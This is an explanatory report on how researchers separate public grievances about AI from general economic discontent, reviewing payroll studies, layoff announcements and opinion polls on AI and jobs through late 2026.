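# Separating Public Grievances About AI from General Economic Discontent

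## What it means to attribute a grievance to AI

Public grievances about artificial intelligence (AI) are complaints about the technology, the companies that build it and the data centers that run it. Some people fear for their jobs, while others object to surveillance, higher electricity bills or machines that nobody can fully control. General economic discontent is dissatisfaction with prices, jobs, pay or the economy's direction that would exist even without AI. The same person often has both, and economists and political scientists have been trying to tell them apart.

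Whether a grievance is about AI or the wider economy matters for predicting how far voters will let AI development go. Anger that comes from a weak job market should fade when hiring recovers, while anger at AI itself could grow even during a boom. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) cites J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures showing that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against development in the November 2026 US midterm elections. It also describes data centers as a proxy for broader worries about affordability, but post-election polls conflict on this point.

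A bookkeeper who reads about AI every day might blame it for losing her job when her employer cut staff because high interest rates had made its loans too expensive. A translator might lose his job to software and blame immigrants. Both have a real grievance, but both have misattributed it by blaming one cause for harm that another produced. A pollster would count her as angry at AI and him as angry about immigration, and so would record the wrong cause for both grievances.

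Economists disagree about the bookkeeper's case. In *The Trouble with Timing*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argued that the slump in entry-level hiring came too early for AI to be its main cause. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), their preferred explanation was the US Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which totaled more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. On the translator's case, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc note in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that populist leaders attack offshoring far more often than technology, though technology seems to have displaced more workers. They argue that this is because offshoring benefits foreigners whom voters can identify as an out-group, while automation has no such beneficiary. AI may attract more blame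 than earlier automation, since the companies that stand to gain from it are well known.

### Three questions

Attributing a grievance to AI raises three questions: whether AI caused the hardship, what people believe caused it, and how the hardship and the belief affect the way people vote, protest or answer surveys. Evidence on one of these is routinely offered as evidence on another. Each answer depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

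Whether AI caused a bookkeeper's job loss depends on whether she would still have lost her job in a world with the same interest rates, customers and managers but no AI. Nobody can observe that world. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) doubt that interest rates explain the fall in entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, but they concede that no experiment exists to compare a world with AI to one without. An employer's stated reason can't replace that comparison, because it reflects the company's plans or public relations and doesn't show whether the company would have kept those workers without AI. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas that links 112,000 US corporate job losses to AI in 2026, but describes the evidence as patchy.

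Labor economists may establish that AI reduced hiring of junior programmers by some percentage and still be unable to tell a particular programmer whether AI is the reason nobody called her back. Her vote, though, will follow her own view of her case. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the same problem of attribution with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. Comparing people who take a drug with similar people who do not can establish whether it raises the risk, but not whether a particular woman would have fallen ill anyway. Dawid and Musio show that even good data usually narrow that answer only to a range of probabilities.

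It is easier to find out what people believe, because researchers can ask them, but explaining the belief is harder. The counterfactual here is whether the bookkeeper would still blame AI for the same job loss if she had read different news, or if her manager had talked about borrowing costs. People's fears can also far exceed any harm that has occurred. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) within two years at 20%. The team then looked at job postings and layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their estimates leaned toward harm, but the changes were not statistically significant.

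That study also shows why exposure should be distinguished from harm. Exposure is how far imports, robots or AI could affect the work of a person, occupation or region, whether or not any harm has occurred. Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21%, compared with 16% among less exposed workers, but neither exposure nor fear was associated with measurable job loss. Exposure is therefore a poor guide to which workers have been harmed, though it may be a decent guide to which workers are worried.

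The question about political behavior requires two counterfactuals: how the bookkeeper would have voted if she had kept her job, and how she would have voted if she had lost it but blamed the central bank. A researcher who compares laid-off workers who blame AI with employed workers who do not cannot tell whether hardship or belief explains the difference in their votes, because the groups differ in both.

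### Blame and cause in the same table

Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that 1,000 people have lost their jobs and that someone knows the true cause of each loss.

| | Blame AI | Blame something else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI caused the loss | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Something else caused the loss | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of these people, 10% lost their jobs to AI, but a pollster would report 20%. The poll counts 140 people who wrongly blame AI and leaves out 40 who don't recognize AI's part in their job loss, so it overcounts by 100 people, or ten percentage points.

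With different numbers, the poll can understate AI's role instead. Suppose AI causes 300 of 1,000 job losses, and 90 of those 300 people blame it, along with 40 of the other 700. Then 13% blame AI, although it caused 30% of the losses. The number of people who wrongly blame AI can also equal the number who fail to blame it when it was the cause. The poll then gives the right percentage despite being wrong about many individuals, so agreement between a poll and job-market data is weaker evidence than it looks.

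A concern is AI-specific if it changes when AI, or beliefs about AI, change while economic conditions stay the same. This makes the 140 people who wrongly blame AI hard to classify. The general economy caused their job losses, but their anger at AI would shift if they came to believe a different account of what happened, so the anger counts as AI-specific even though the injury does not. Their anger is as politically real as that of the 60 who blame AI correctly, and a senator counting letters cannot tell the two groups apart and has little reason to try.

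### Why a clean split may not exist

Many job losses have more than one cause, which the table does not allow for. A firm might have kept its staff through high interest rates if no software could have taken over the work, and might not have adopted the software if interest rates had been low.

Epidemiologists met this problem long ago with smoking and asbestos. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease, of which 21 need both exposures. Removing smoking alone would prevent 30 cases (86%), and removing asbestos alone would prevent 25 (71%). These percentages add up to 157% because removing either exposure would prevent the 21 joint cases, so they are counted once for each cause.

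Opposition to AI could work the same way. Here is another invented example, giving the share of people who oppose AI under four sets of conditions.

| | Low AI exposure | High AI exposure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong economy | 10% | 15% |
| Weak economy | 20% | 40% |

A weak economy alone adds 10 points to the starting 10%. High exposure alone adds 5. Together they add 30, so 15 of those points come from the combination. One possible explanation is that people whose work AI can do, such as copywriters, worry little when other jobs are plentiful but panic when they are scarce.

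If the economy recovered while exposure stayed high, opposition would fall from 40% to 15%, so 25 points of the 30-point rise can be attributed to the economy. If exposure were removed while the economy stayed weak, opposition would fall to 20%, so 20 points can be attributed to AI. Both attributions are correct, but they can't be added together because they total 45 points, more than the whole rise.

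The Shapley decomposition, a common way to force the shares to sum to 100%, adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each contributes. In the example, the economy would get 17.5 points and AI exposure 12.5. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, applied the method to fear of AI's effect on jobs, using a survey of over 1,500 American workers. Of the variation in fear that the statistical model could explain, pessimistic beliefs about work and the economy accounted for 47%, use of AI tools for about 37%, and personal characteristics such as age and income for the rest. These shares are useful summaries of which factors are associated with fear. But dividing any overlap evenly is a convention, and 47% is not an estimate of how much worry would vanish if pessimism did.

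The size of the combined effect also depends on how it is measured. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that an interaction, a joint effect that differs from the separate effects put together, can appear on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale or both. In the example, a weak economy doubles opposition and high exposure multiplies it by 1.5. Multiplying these effects gives 30%, which leaves 10 points of the 40% unexplained, compared with 15 points when the effects are added. If the last figure had been 30%, a researcher would have found an interaction by adding the effects but not by multiplying them.

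### Whose hardship, and how much it counts

The grievances discussed so far have been personal, but much political concern is sociotropic, meaning that people worry about the country or society rather than their own income or job. *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* (Kinder and Kiewiet, 1979) studied US congressional elections from 1956 to 1976 and found that voters who had recently been hit by unemployment or were unhappy with their finances were little inclined to punish the governing party for it. Their judgments about national business conditions, and about which party could manage them, influenced their votes instead. Kinder and Kiewiet's 1981 article *Sociotropic Politics* developed the idea further. Sociotropic worry can still be self-interested, since people may treat national news as a forecast of their own prospects.

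If AI follows that pattern, the number of workers it has displaced will badly underpredict its political effect. People do worry about AI more for society than for themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that in October 2025, 48.6% of American adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 24.1% considered it so for themselves. The Economic Innovation Group found a similar gap on work, with 42% seeing a threat to jobs in general and 24% a threat to their own career. People can even expect AI to take their own job but help their industry. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers in four countries. Among those who expected AI to replace them, between 44% and 54% of each group that valued work for its own sake, for community or for status still expected AI to improve the availability of work in their industry,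 compared with 23% of those who saw a job mainly as a transaction.

A grievance also has to matter enough to act on. Position is which side a person takes on an issue, and salience is how much weight the issue carries when that person votes or acts. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centers in their area, 31% strongly. Those figures measure position. Taxes, abortion or party loyalty may still lead some of these opponents to vote for a candidate who welcomes data centers. When a ballot measure asks only about data centers, votes depend almost entirely on position, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from local referendums to races for Congress.

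### Confounding and reverse causation

Confounding is a problem in almost every attempt to use data to attribute a grievance to AI. It occurs when something else influences both the suspected cause and the outcome, so that the two move together without one producing the other. In Dawid and Musio's example, a doctor gives one treatment mainly to sicker patients, so the treatment looks harmful even if it does nothing. The Economic Innovation Group found that workers who were pessimistic about good jobs, society's respect for hard work or their own careers were 18 to 26 percentage points more likely to call AI a threat to jobs. Pessimism about the economy may make people more worried about AI, or a long and humiliating job search may have produced both.

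Fear of AI may have caused the economic gloom rather than resulted from it, which would be reverse causation. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that, before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, unemployment risk was lower when the Federal Reserve's policy rate was higher. The paper rejects the interpretation that raising rates protects jobs, because the central bank raises rates when the labor market is strong. Similarly, Kinder and Kiewiet found that voters' judgments of the economy stemmed partly from their party loyalties, so if economic pessimism is linked to voting against the government, people's vote may shape their pessimism rather than the reverse.

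The evidence on people who use AI suffers from both problems. In the Economic Innovation Group's survey, workers who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely to see it as a threat to jobs. The think tank suggests that people worry less once they use the tools and see their limits, but people who fear AI may instead avoid it. Hartley and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Workers who used generative AI on the job put their chance of losing that job to it at 25%, against 18% for those who did not. The two surveys asked different questions, and neither team randomly assigned people to use AI, so the results don't establish whether using it makes people more or less worried.

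### Objections that are not about money

Some opposition to AI has no economic cause. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) lists privacy violations, surveillance and loss of control alongside job displacement among the public's main concerns, and notes American unease about AI controlled by distrusted companies such as Facebook. Eom and colleagues found that 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should not be crossed. They also found that 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, though nearly half disagreed. Someone who objects to facial recognition cameras would still object to them at full employment. These non-economic concerns are AI-specific by the definition above, and it would be a mistake to treat them as economic grievances.

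Distrust of technology firms is the hardest of these grievances to attribute to AI. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) describes a HarrisX and Merit America survey of 3,048 lower-wage workers, in which 64% rejected the idea that Silicon Valley cares about AI's impact on ordinary citizens. Some of those workers probably think that banks don't care about ordinary citizens either. Their distrust is specific to AI only to the extent that it would change with what AI companies do or what people believe about those companies.

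If fear of AI were mainly economic hardship in disguise, people who are worse off should worry about AI more. Education offers a rough check. In the data of Eom and colleagues, 48.3% of people with a high-school education or less saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48.1% of those with a four-year degree. Opposition to federal funding for AI research did differ by education, at 38.8% and 27.2% respectively. Education is a crude measure of economic security, and graduates tend to work in jobs more exposed to AI, so two opposite effects could be cancelling out in the risk figures. Still, if the disguise theory were right, both perceived risk and opposition to funding should have varied with education.

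## Job-market data on whether AI caused the hardship

Polls can show how many people blame AI for losing work, but checking whether they are right takes evidence that doesn't depend on opinions of AI. Economists use payroll records, tax registers and job postings. Their estimates of AI's effect on jobs since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 conflict, partly because they cover different workers and years.

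The wider job market makes AI's effect harder to isolate. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Associated Press' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists had already been describing a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep their staff but hire few new people. Rugaber (2026), in *It's a bad time to hunt for new jobs*, put the hiring rate, or monthly hires as a share of total employment, at 3.2% in November 2025. It had last been that low in March 2013, when unemployment was 7.5%. People who lose a job usually hear some reason for it, even if it is false, but applicants who get no reply seldom learn why they were rejected.

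### How exposure indices work

There is no record of which jobs AI has taken, so researchers begin by ranking occupations by their exposure to AI. The most common approach rates individual tasks. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) took the task lists in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had human raters and the language model GPT-4 judge whether a chatbot could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task counts fully if a chatbot alone could do that, half if the chatbot would need extra software, and not at all otherwise. If a job has ten equally important tasks, and a chatbot alone would be enough for four and would need extra software for another four, the job's score is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

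Patents offer another way to rank occupations. Michael Webb (2020) compared the wording of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks, so an occupation scores high if many patents describe machines doing what its workers do. But inventors patent things years before employers can buy them, and many patents never become products.

A newer kind of index measures how people use chatbots. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic matches conversations with its chatbot Claude to the O*NET tasks they resemble, and separates conversations in which Claude does a task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it. The index covers only one company's customers, who may not be typical of workers in their occupations.

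*Who is Afraid of AI?* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2026) lists data analysts, software developers and translators among the occupations most exposed to AI, and construction labourers and nursing aides among the least. The most exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, many of them for graduates, so in every study that relies on exposure, anything else that hurt such jobs after 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

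The usual research design, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in employment in occupations less exposed to AI from the change in more exposed ones. If translators' jobs fell by 10% while nursing aides' jobs grew by 5%, the estimated effect would be a loss of 15 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if employment in the two occupations would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether it did so before ChatGPT, but not whether it would have continued to.

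### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), use records from the payroll company ADP. They first released the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

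Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, so the exposed group is 19% smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the other group. In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

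Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a steep fall in their employment has little effect on the total. The study therefore doesn't support the belief that AI has already caused mass unemployment, though it gives some support to a 23-year-old who blames AI for the lack of junior programming jobs.

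Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the shortfall to firms hiring fewer people. The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell, and by at least as much as it did in less exposed occupations.

The evidence that points most directly to AI comes from records of Claude conversations. In occupations where the use of Claude to do the work was one standard deviation above average, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 points lower. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and continued to shrink with age. Using Claude as a helper was not significantly associated with young people's employment, and was associated with small gains among workers over 40. Higher interest rates don't readily explain why beginners would be hit hardest in the occupations where people hand tasks over to a chatbot.

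The 19% figure may be too high for the country as a whole. ADP's sample overrepresents larger firms and more exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points among young workers in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that included zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, locates the discrepancy mainly in education, health care and public administration, and attributes part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

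They also changed their headline measure. Earlier versions led with estimates that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, which showed a decline of 13% and later 16%. In the revision, they lead with the simpler comparison, which needs no modeling choices, and concede that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how researchers set them up.

### Near-zero effects in Denmark and gains across sectors

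An occupation's exposure to AI does not show which employers have adopted it, so *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed workers in Denmark. The surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. The second drew responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The study linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

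The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, even for people who used chatbots every day, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The study's first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects above 1% in 2025 (FlowingData, 2025), so the update is slightly less precise but reaches a similar result. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who moved to a new occupation than for other employed workers, but too few people moved to change the average.

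Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in the decline between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not. If chatbots had caused the decline by replacing junior staff, it should have been clearest in the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

That argument has gaps. About 40% of workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor offered tools or training had still used one at work, so the comparison group was partly using AI too. A firm that ignores AI could also lose customers to one that adopts it, or hire less because it expects AI to do the work soon. In either case AI would reduce hiring at both kinds of workplace, and comparing them would not show the effect.

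Using US data through 2024, Johnston and Makridis found that sectors more exposed to AI had higher employment. Their result is compatible with the ADP findings, because a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Engberg and colleagues detected no effect of exposure on firms' total employment but found a shift toward more skilled staff. Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, found that early-career hiring in exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, although some of the decline may have begun earlier.

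Some results may be reassuring only because their data are older. The Danish records and the data Johnston and Makridis used both end in 2024, while the ADP records run to mid-2026, when the gap in them was still widening.

### Rival explanations for weak white-collar hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adjusting for them one at a time. The table shows the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that have been in the data since 2018. The margin of error is roughly two standard errors either way.

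| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilized and then declined. But the sensitivity measure relies on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected the production of goods, and it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software or consulting firms. So Iscenko and Curto Millet could still be right that higher rates started the slump, though rates don't explain well why it kept getting worse.

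Post-pandemic overhiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then fell back. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by about November 2022. The other 17 came afterward and left relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. Excluding computer occupations, where the hiring boom was best known, barely changes the result, and excluding technology firms changes it only a little.

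Tariffs are the weakest of the usual alternative explanations because the large US increases came in 2025, and the ADP data already showed a 13-point gap between 2022 and 2024. Tariffs also affect whole firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm to remove firm-wide shocks. Young workers' employment still tended to fall in the more exposed jobs, though the precision of the estimates varied with the sample. Tariffs may have made employers more cautious since 2025, but none of these tests measures that directly.

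Adjusting for education narrows the gap the most, by roughly half. One reading is that pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, which would have hurt them with or without AI. The other is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to tell which is correct. But among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, those most exposed to AI lost jobs while the least exposed gained them, so damage to graduates cannot explain the whole gap.

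Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and employment was much weaker after accounting for remote work. The link remained after the same adjustment in the ADP data, and the two teams have not fully explained the difference.

The rival explanation closest to general economic discontent is the hiring slump. Many AI-exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and a freeze on all hiring would hurt that age group most even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not need a degree, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

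With all three adjustments, the estimated gap is 8 points, and its margin of error runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, but the job-market data do not yet show by how much.

### What laid-off workers report

In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked unemployed adults whether they were out of work because of a layoff, and 6% said yes. When Gallup asked that group to describe, in their own words, the primary reason their employer let them go, only 1% named AI or automation, according to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*.

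An open question like this avoids suggesting AI to people, as a list of possible causes might. But it asks for the primary reason, so it misses workers who thought AI had contributed to a decision driven mostly by costs. Many people gave reasons such as restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. James and Pendell point out that AI could be behind any of these without the worker knowing. A manager who expects software to take over a team's work will often describe the change as a restructuring.

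The question also went only to people who had been laid off and were still unemployed. It left out people who had since found other work and graduates who had never been hired, and the payroll evidence suggests that AI has affected graduates most. So the 1% figure is good evidence that few laid-off Americans blamed AI in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about how many lost work because of it.

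The same survey found that 62% of laid-off workers rarely or never used AI, compared with 50% of employed workers. The difference held after accounting for age, education and industry. Workers who avoid AI may be more vulnerable to layoffs, or people in declining roles may have had less reason or opportunity to use it.

### What employers announce

Employers blame AI far more often. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), written for the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, lists 75,321 announced job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October. Companies attributed 28% of them to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). From January through November, they attributed 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial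 site 中财网.

The 21% of announced cuts and Gallup's 1% of laid-off workers do not necessarily conflict, because they are shares of very different totals. Challenger counted 692,510 announced cuts in eleven months. US employers carried out 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026 alone, according to government figures that James and Pendell cite. At that pace, employers would make about 21 million in eleven months, and the 142,393 announced cuts attributed to AI would equal about 0.7% of that total. The comparison is rough, since announced cuts are plans and discharges include people fired for poor performance. Still, AI would be a small direct cause of layoffs even if every employer's attribution were accurate.

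Some critics think that employers should not be taken at their word when they blame job cuts on AI, because automating sounds more forward-looking than admitting to weak sales or careless hiring. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that claims of AI replacing workers en masse do not match the labor data.

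The pattern of announcements gives the critics some support. Companies had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by the end of July. They added only about 8,700 from August through October, and then nearly 21,000 in November. The amount of work AI can do did not rise and fall like that, so the count must depend heavily on when a few large companies publish their plans. Some of the planned cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so some workers may blame AI for job losses that have not happened yet and may never happen.

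Still, AI may be partly responsible for job cuts even where companies use it as an excuse. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, noted that the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products, and that they tied it to long-term plans for how work gets done. Employers may also hide AI's role if they fear a backlash from staff or customers. A better test would check whether companies that cite AI have installed it and whether they later refill the positions. The Challenger count doesn't record either.

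### The missing white-collar jobs

Layoff counts would miss most of the harm if AI mainly stops firms from hiring. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US tried to measure that harm by estimating how many jobs never appeared. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they extended the 2005 to 2019 growth path of white-collar employment and compared it with actual employment. The projection is about 33.4 million jobs and the actual number is about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

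This is evidence of a white-collar slump, but the method does not isolate AI's effect. The researchers assume the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, so the 1.5 million includes the effect of everything that has changed since 2019. They acknowledge that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. *Rough time for office workers*, published on the institute's site in February 2026, dates the losses in core white-collar sectors to late 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused the first of them.

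The report's other finding is better evidence on whether AI is the cause because it includes a comparison. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. This fits the ADP results, but industries that use AI widely also differ from others in their exposure to interest rates and in how much they overhired.

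RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It has more than $500 million to spend on education and training for workers whom AI may displace, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). That mission gives it a reason to present the problem as large, while companies that sell AI benefit from a reputation for powerful products but not from blame for unemployment. It is not obvious which way those interests would push the estimate, and anyone can check the arithmetic against public employment figures. The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did before 2020.

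## What opinion polls measure when they ask about AI

Payroll records point to harm mainly among young people looking for office work, but four national polls show that worry about AI had spread much further by 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest poll in a yearly series from the Pew Research Center. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) covers Gallup's regular survey with Bentley University. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) describes a poll ABC News ran with the Washington Post and Ipsos. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) introduces an index from Axios and the polling firm CivicScience.

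| Source | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | June 22–28, 3,488 adults | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| Gallup | 2026, adults | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% more harm, 52% equal amounts, 9% more good |
| ABC News | October, Ipsos' standing panel | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
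| Berkowitz | October 1–26, over 7,300 adults online | Six items on AI's effects, its development and data centers | 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 |

In Pew's polls, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. While the total held steady, the share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's polls, the share who think AI does more harm than good has been less steady, at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

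Polls consistently find that most respondents think AI threatens jobs. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected this over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. In an ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 54% saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality. The majorities concerned about inequality were similar at every income level, which is further evidence against the idea that fear of AI is just an expression of economic hardship.

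In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. Economic mood may explain part of the differences between countries, but so may news coverage and trust in government, and 25 countries are too few to separate these effects.

### How the wording changes the answer

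A majority called AI bad in the ABC poll, while 39% in Gallup's said it did more harm than good. ABC offered two answers, whereas Gallup also let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. The two results would be consistent if about a third of that 52% chose "bad" when pressed and the rest chose "good," which would raise the 39% to 57%. The surveys were months apart and worded differently, so the match may be partly luck. But whether a poll finds a majority against AI depends a good deal on whether it offers a neutral answer.

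Letting people say they don't know also lowers the share who say AI is moving too fast. In an Economist/YouGov poll of May 2026, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow (YouGov, 2026). Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked 6,594 people a near-identical question in March. It found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 15% were not sure, an answer missing from YouGov's figures. Excluding those who were not sure raises the 57% to 67%.

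Some differences between polls come from what people were asked to judge. Blue Rose found 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the future development of AI. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that the May poll, which asked about AI's effects on society, found 25% optimistic and 51% pessimistic. A person can expect AI to develop well and still fear its effects. Adults under 35 were among the most optimistic in Blue Rose's data, but three months later Pew found a majority of under-30s more concerned than excited. According to YouGov's account of the May poll, young adults were more likely than older ones to expect AI to bring economic gains for everyone and also more likely to fear for jobs they depend on, which may explain how both could be true.

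"The economy" is an especially ambiguous phrase. In an Economist/YouGov poll from March, 47% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 16% expected them to be positive. YouGov (2026) reports similar results for the economy. Yet in the Axios-CivicScience index, positive answers led by 10 points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, while negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it will create more jobs. People probably take "the economy" to mean jobs and bills, and "economic growth" to mean stock market gains.

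That 40-point gap is some evidence that worry about AI is more than general gloom, because someone gloomy about everything should also expect slow growth. The evidence is limited because these are totals for the whole sample, and the people who expect growth may not be the people who expect job losses.

Asking people about others' experiences can make those experiences seem much more common than they are. Berkowitz mentions an August survey of young adults by Axios and Generation Lab in which more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. If each respondent knows 100 people, and 3 in every 1,000 people have lost a job to AI, about 26% of respondents will know at least one person who has. The result would therefore be compatible with very few job losses, even if every respondent were right about the cause.

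### Many worry about AI, but few name it

Polls that ask people to choose their most important issue give a very different impression. The best evidence comes from a Pew survey of 3,554 adults, conducted July 6–12, 2026, and reported in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). Pew asked which one issue people most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Half the sample answered in their own words, and the other half picked from five issues or wrote in another.

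| Issue | Own words | From the list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not offered |
| Not sure or no answer | 27% | 2% |

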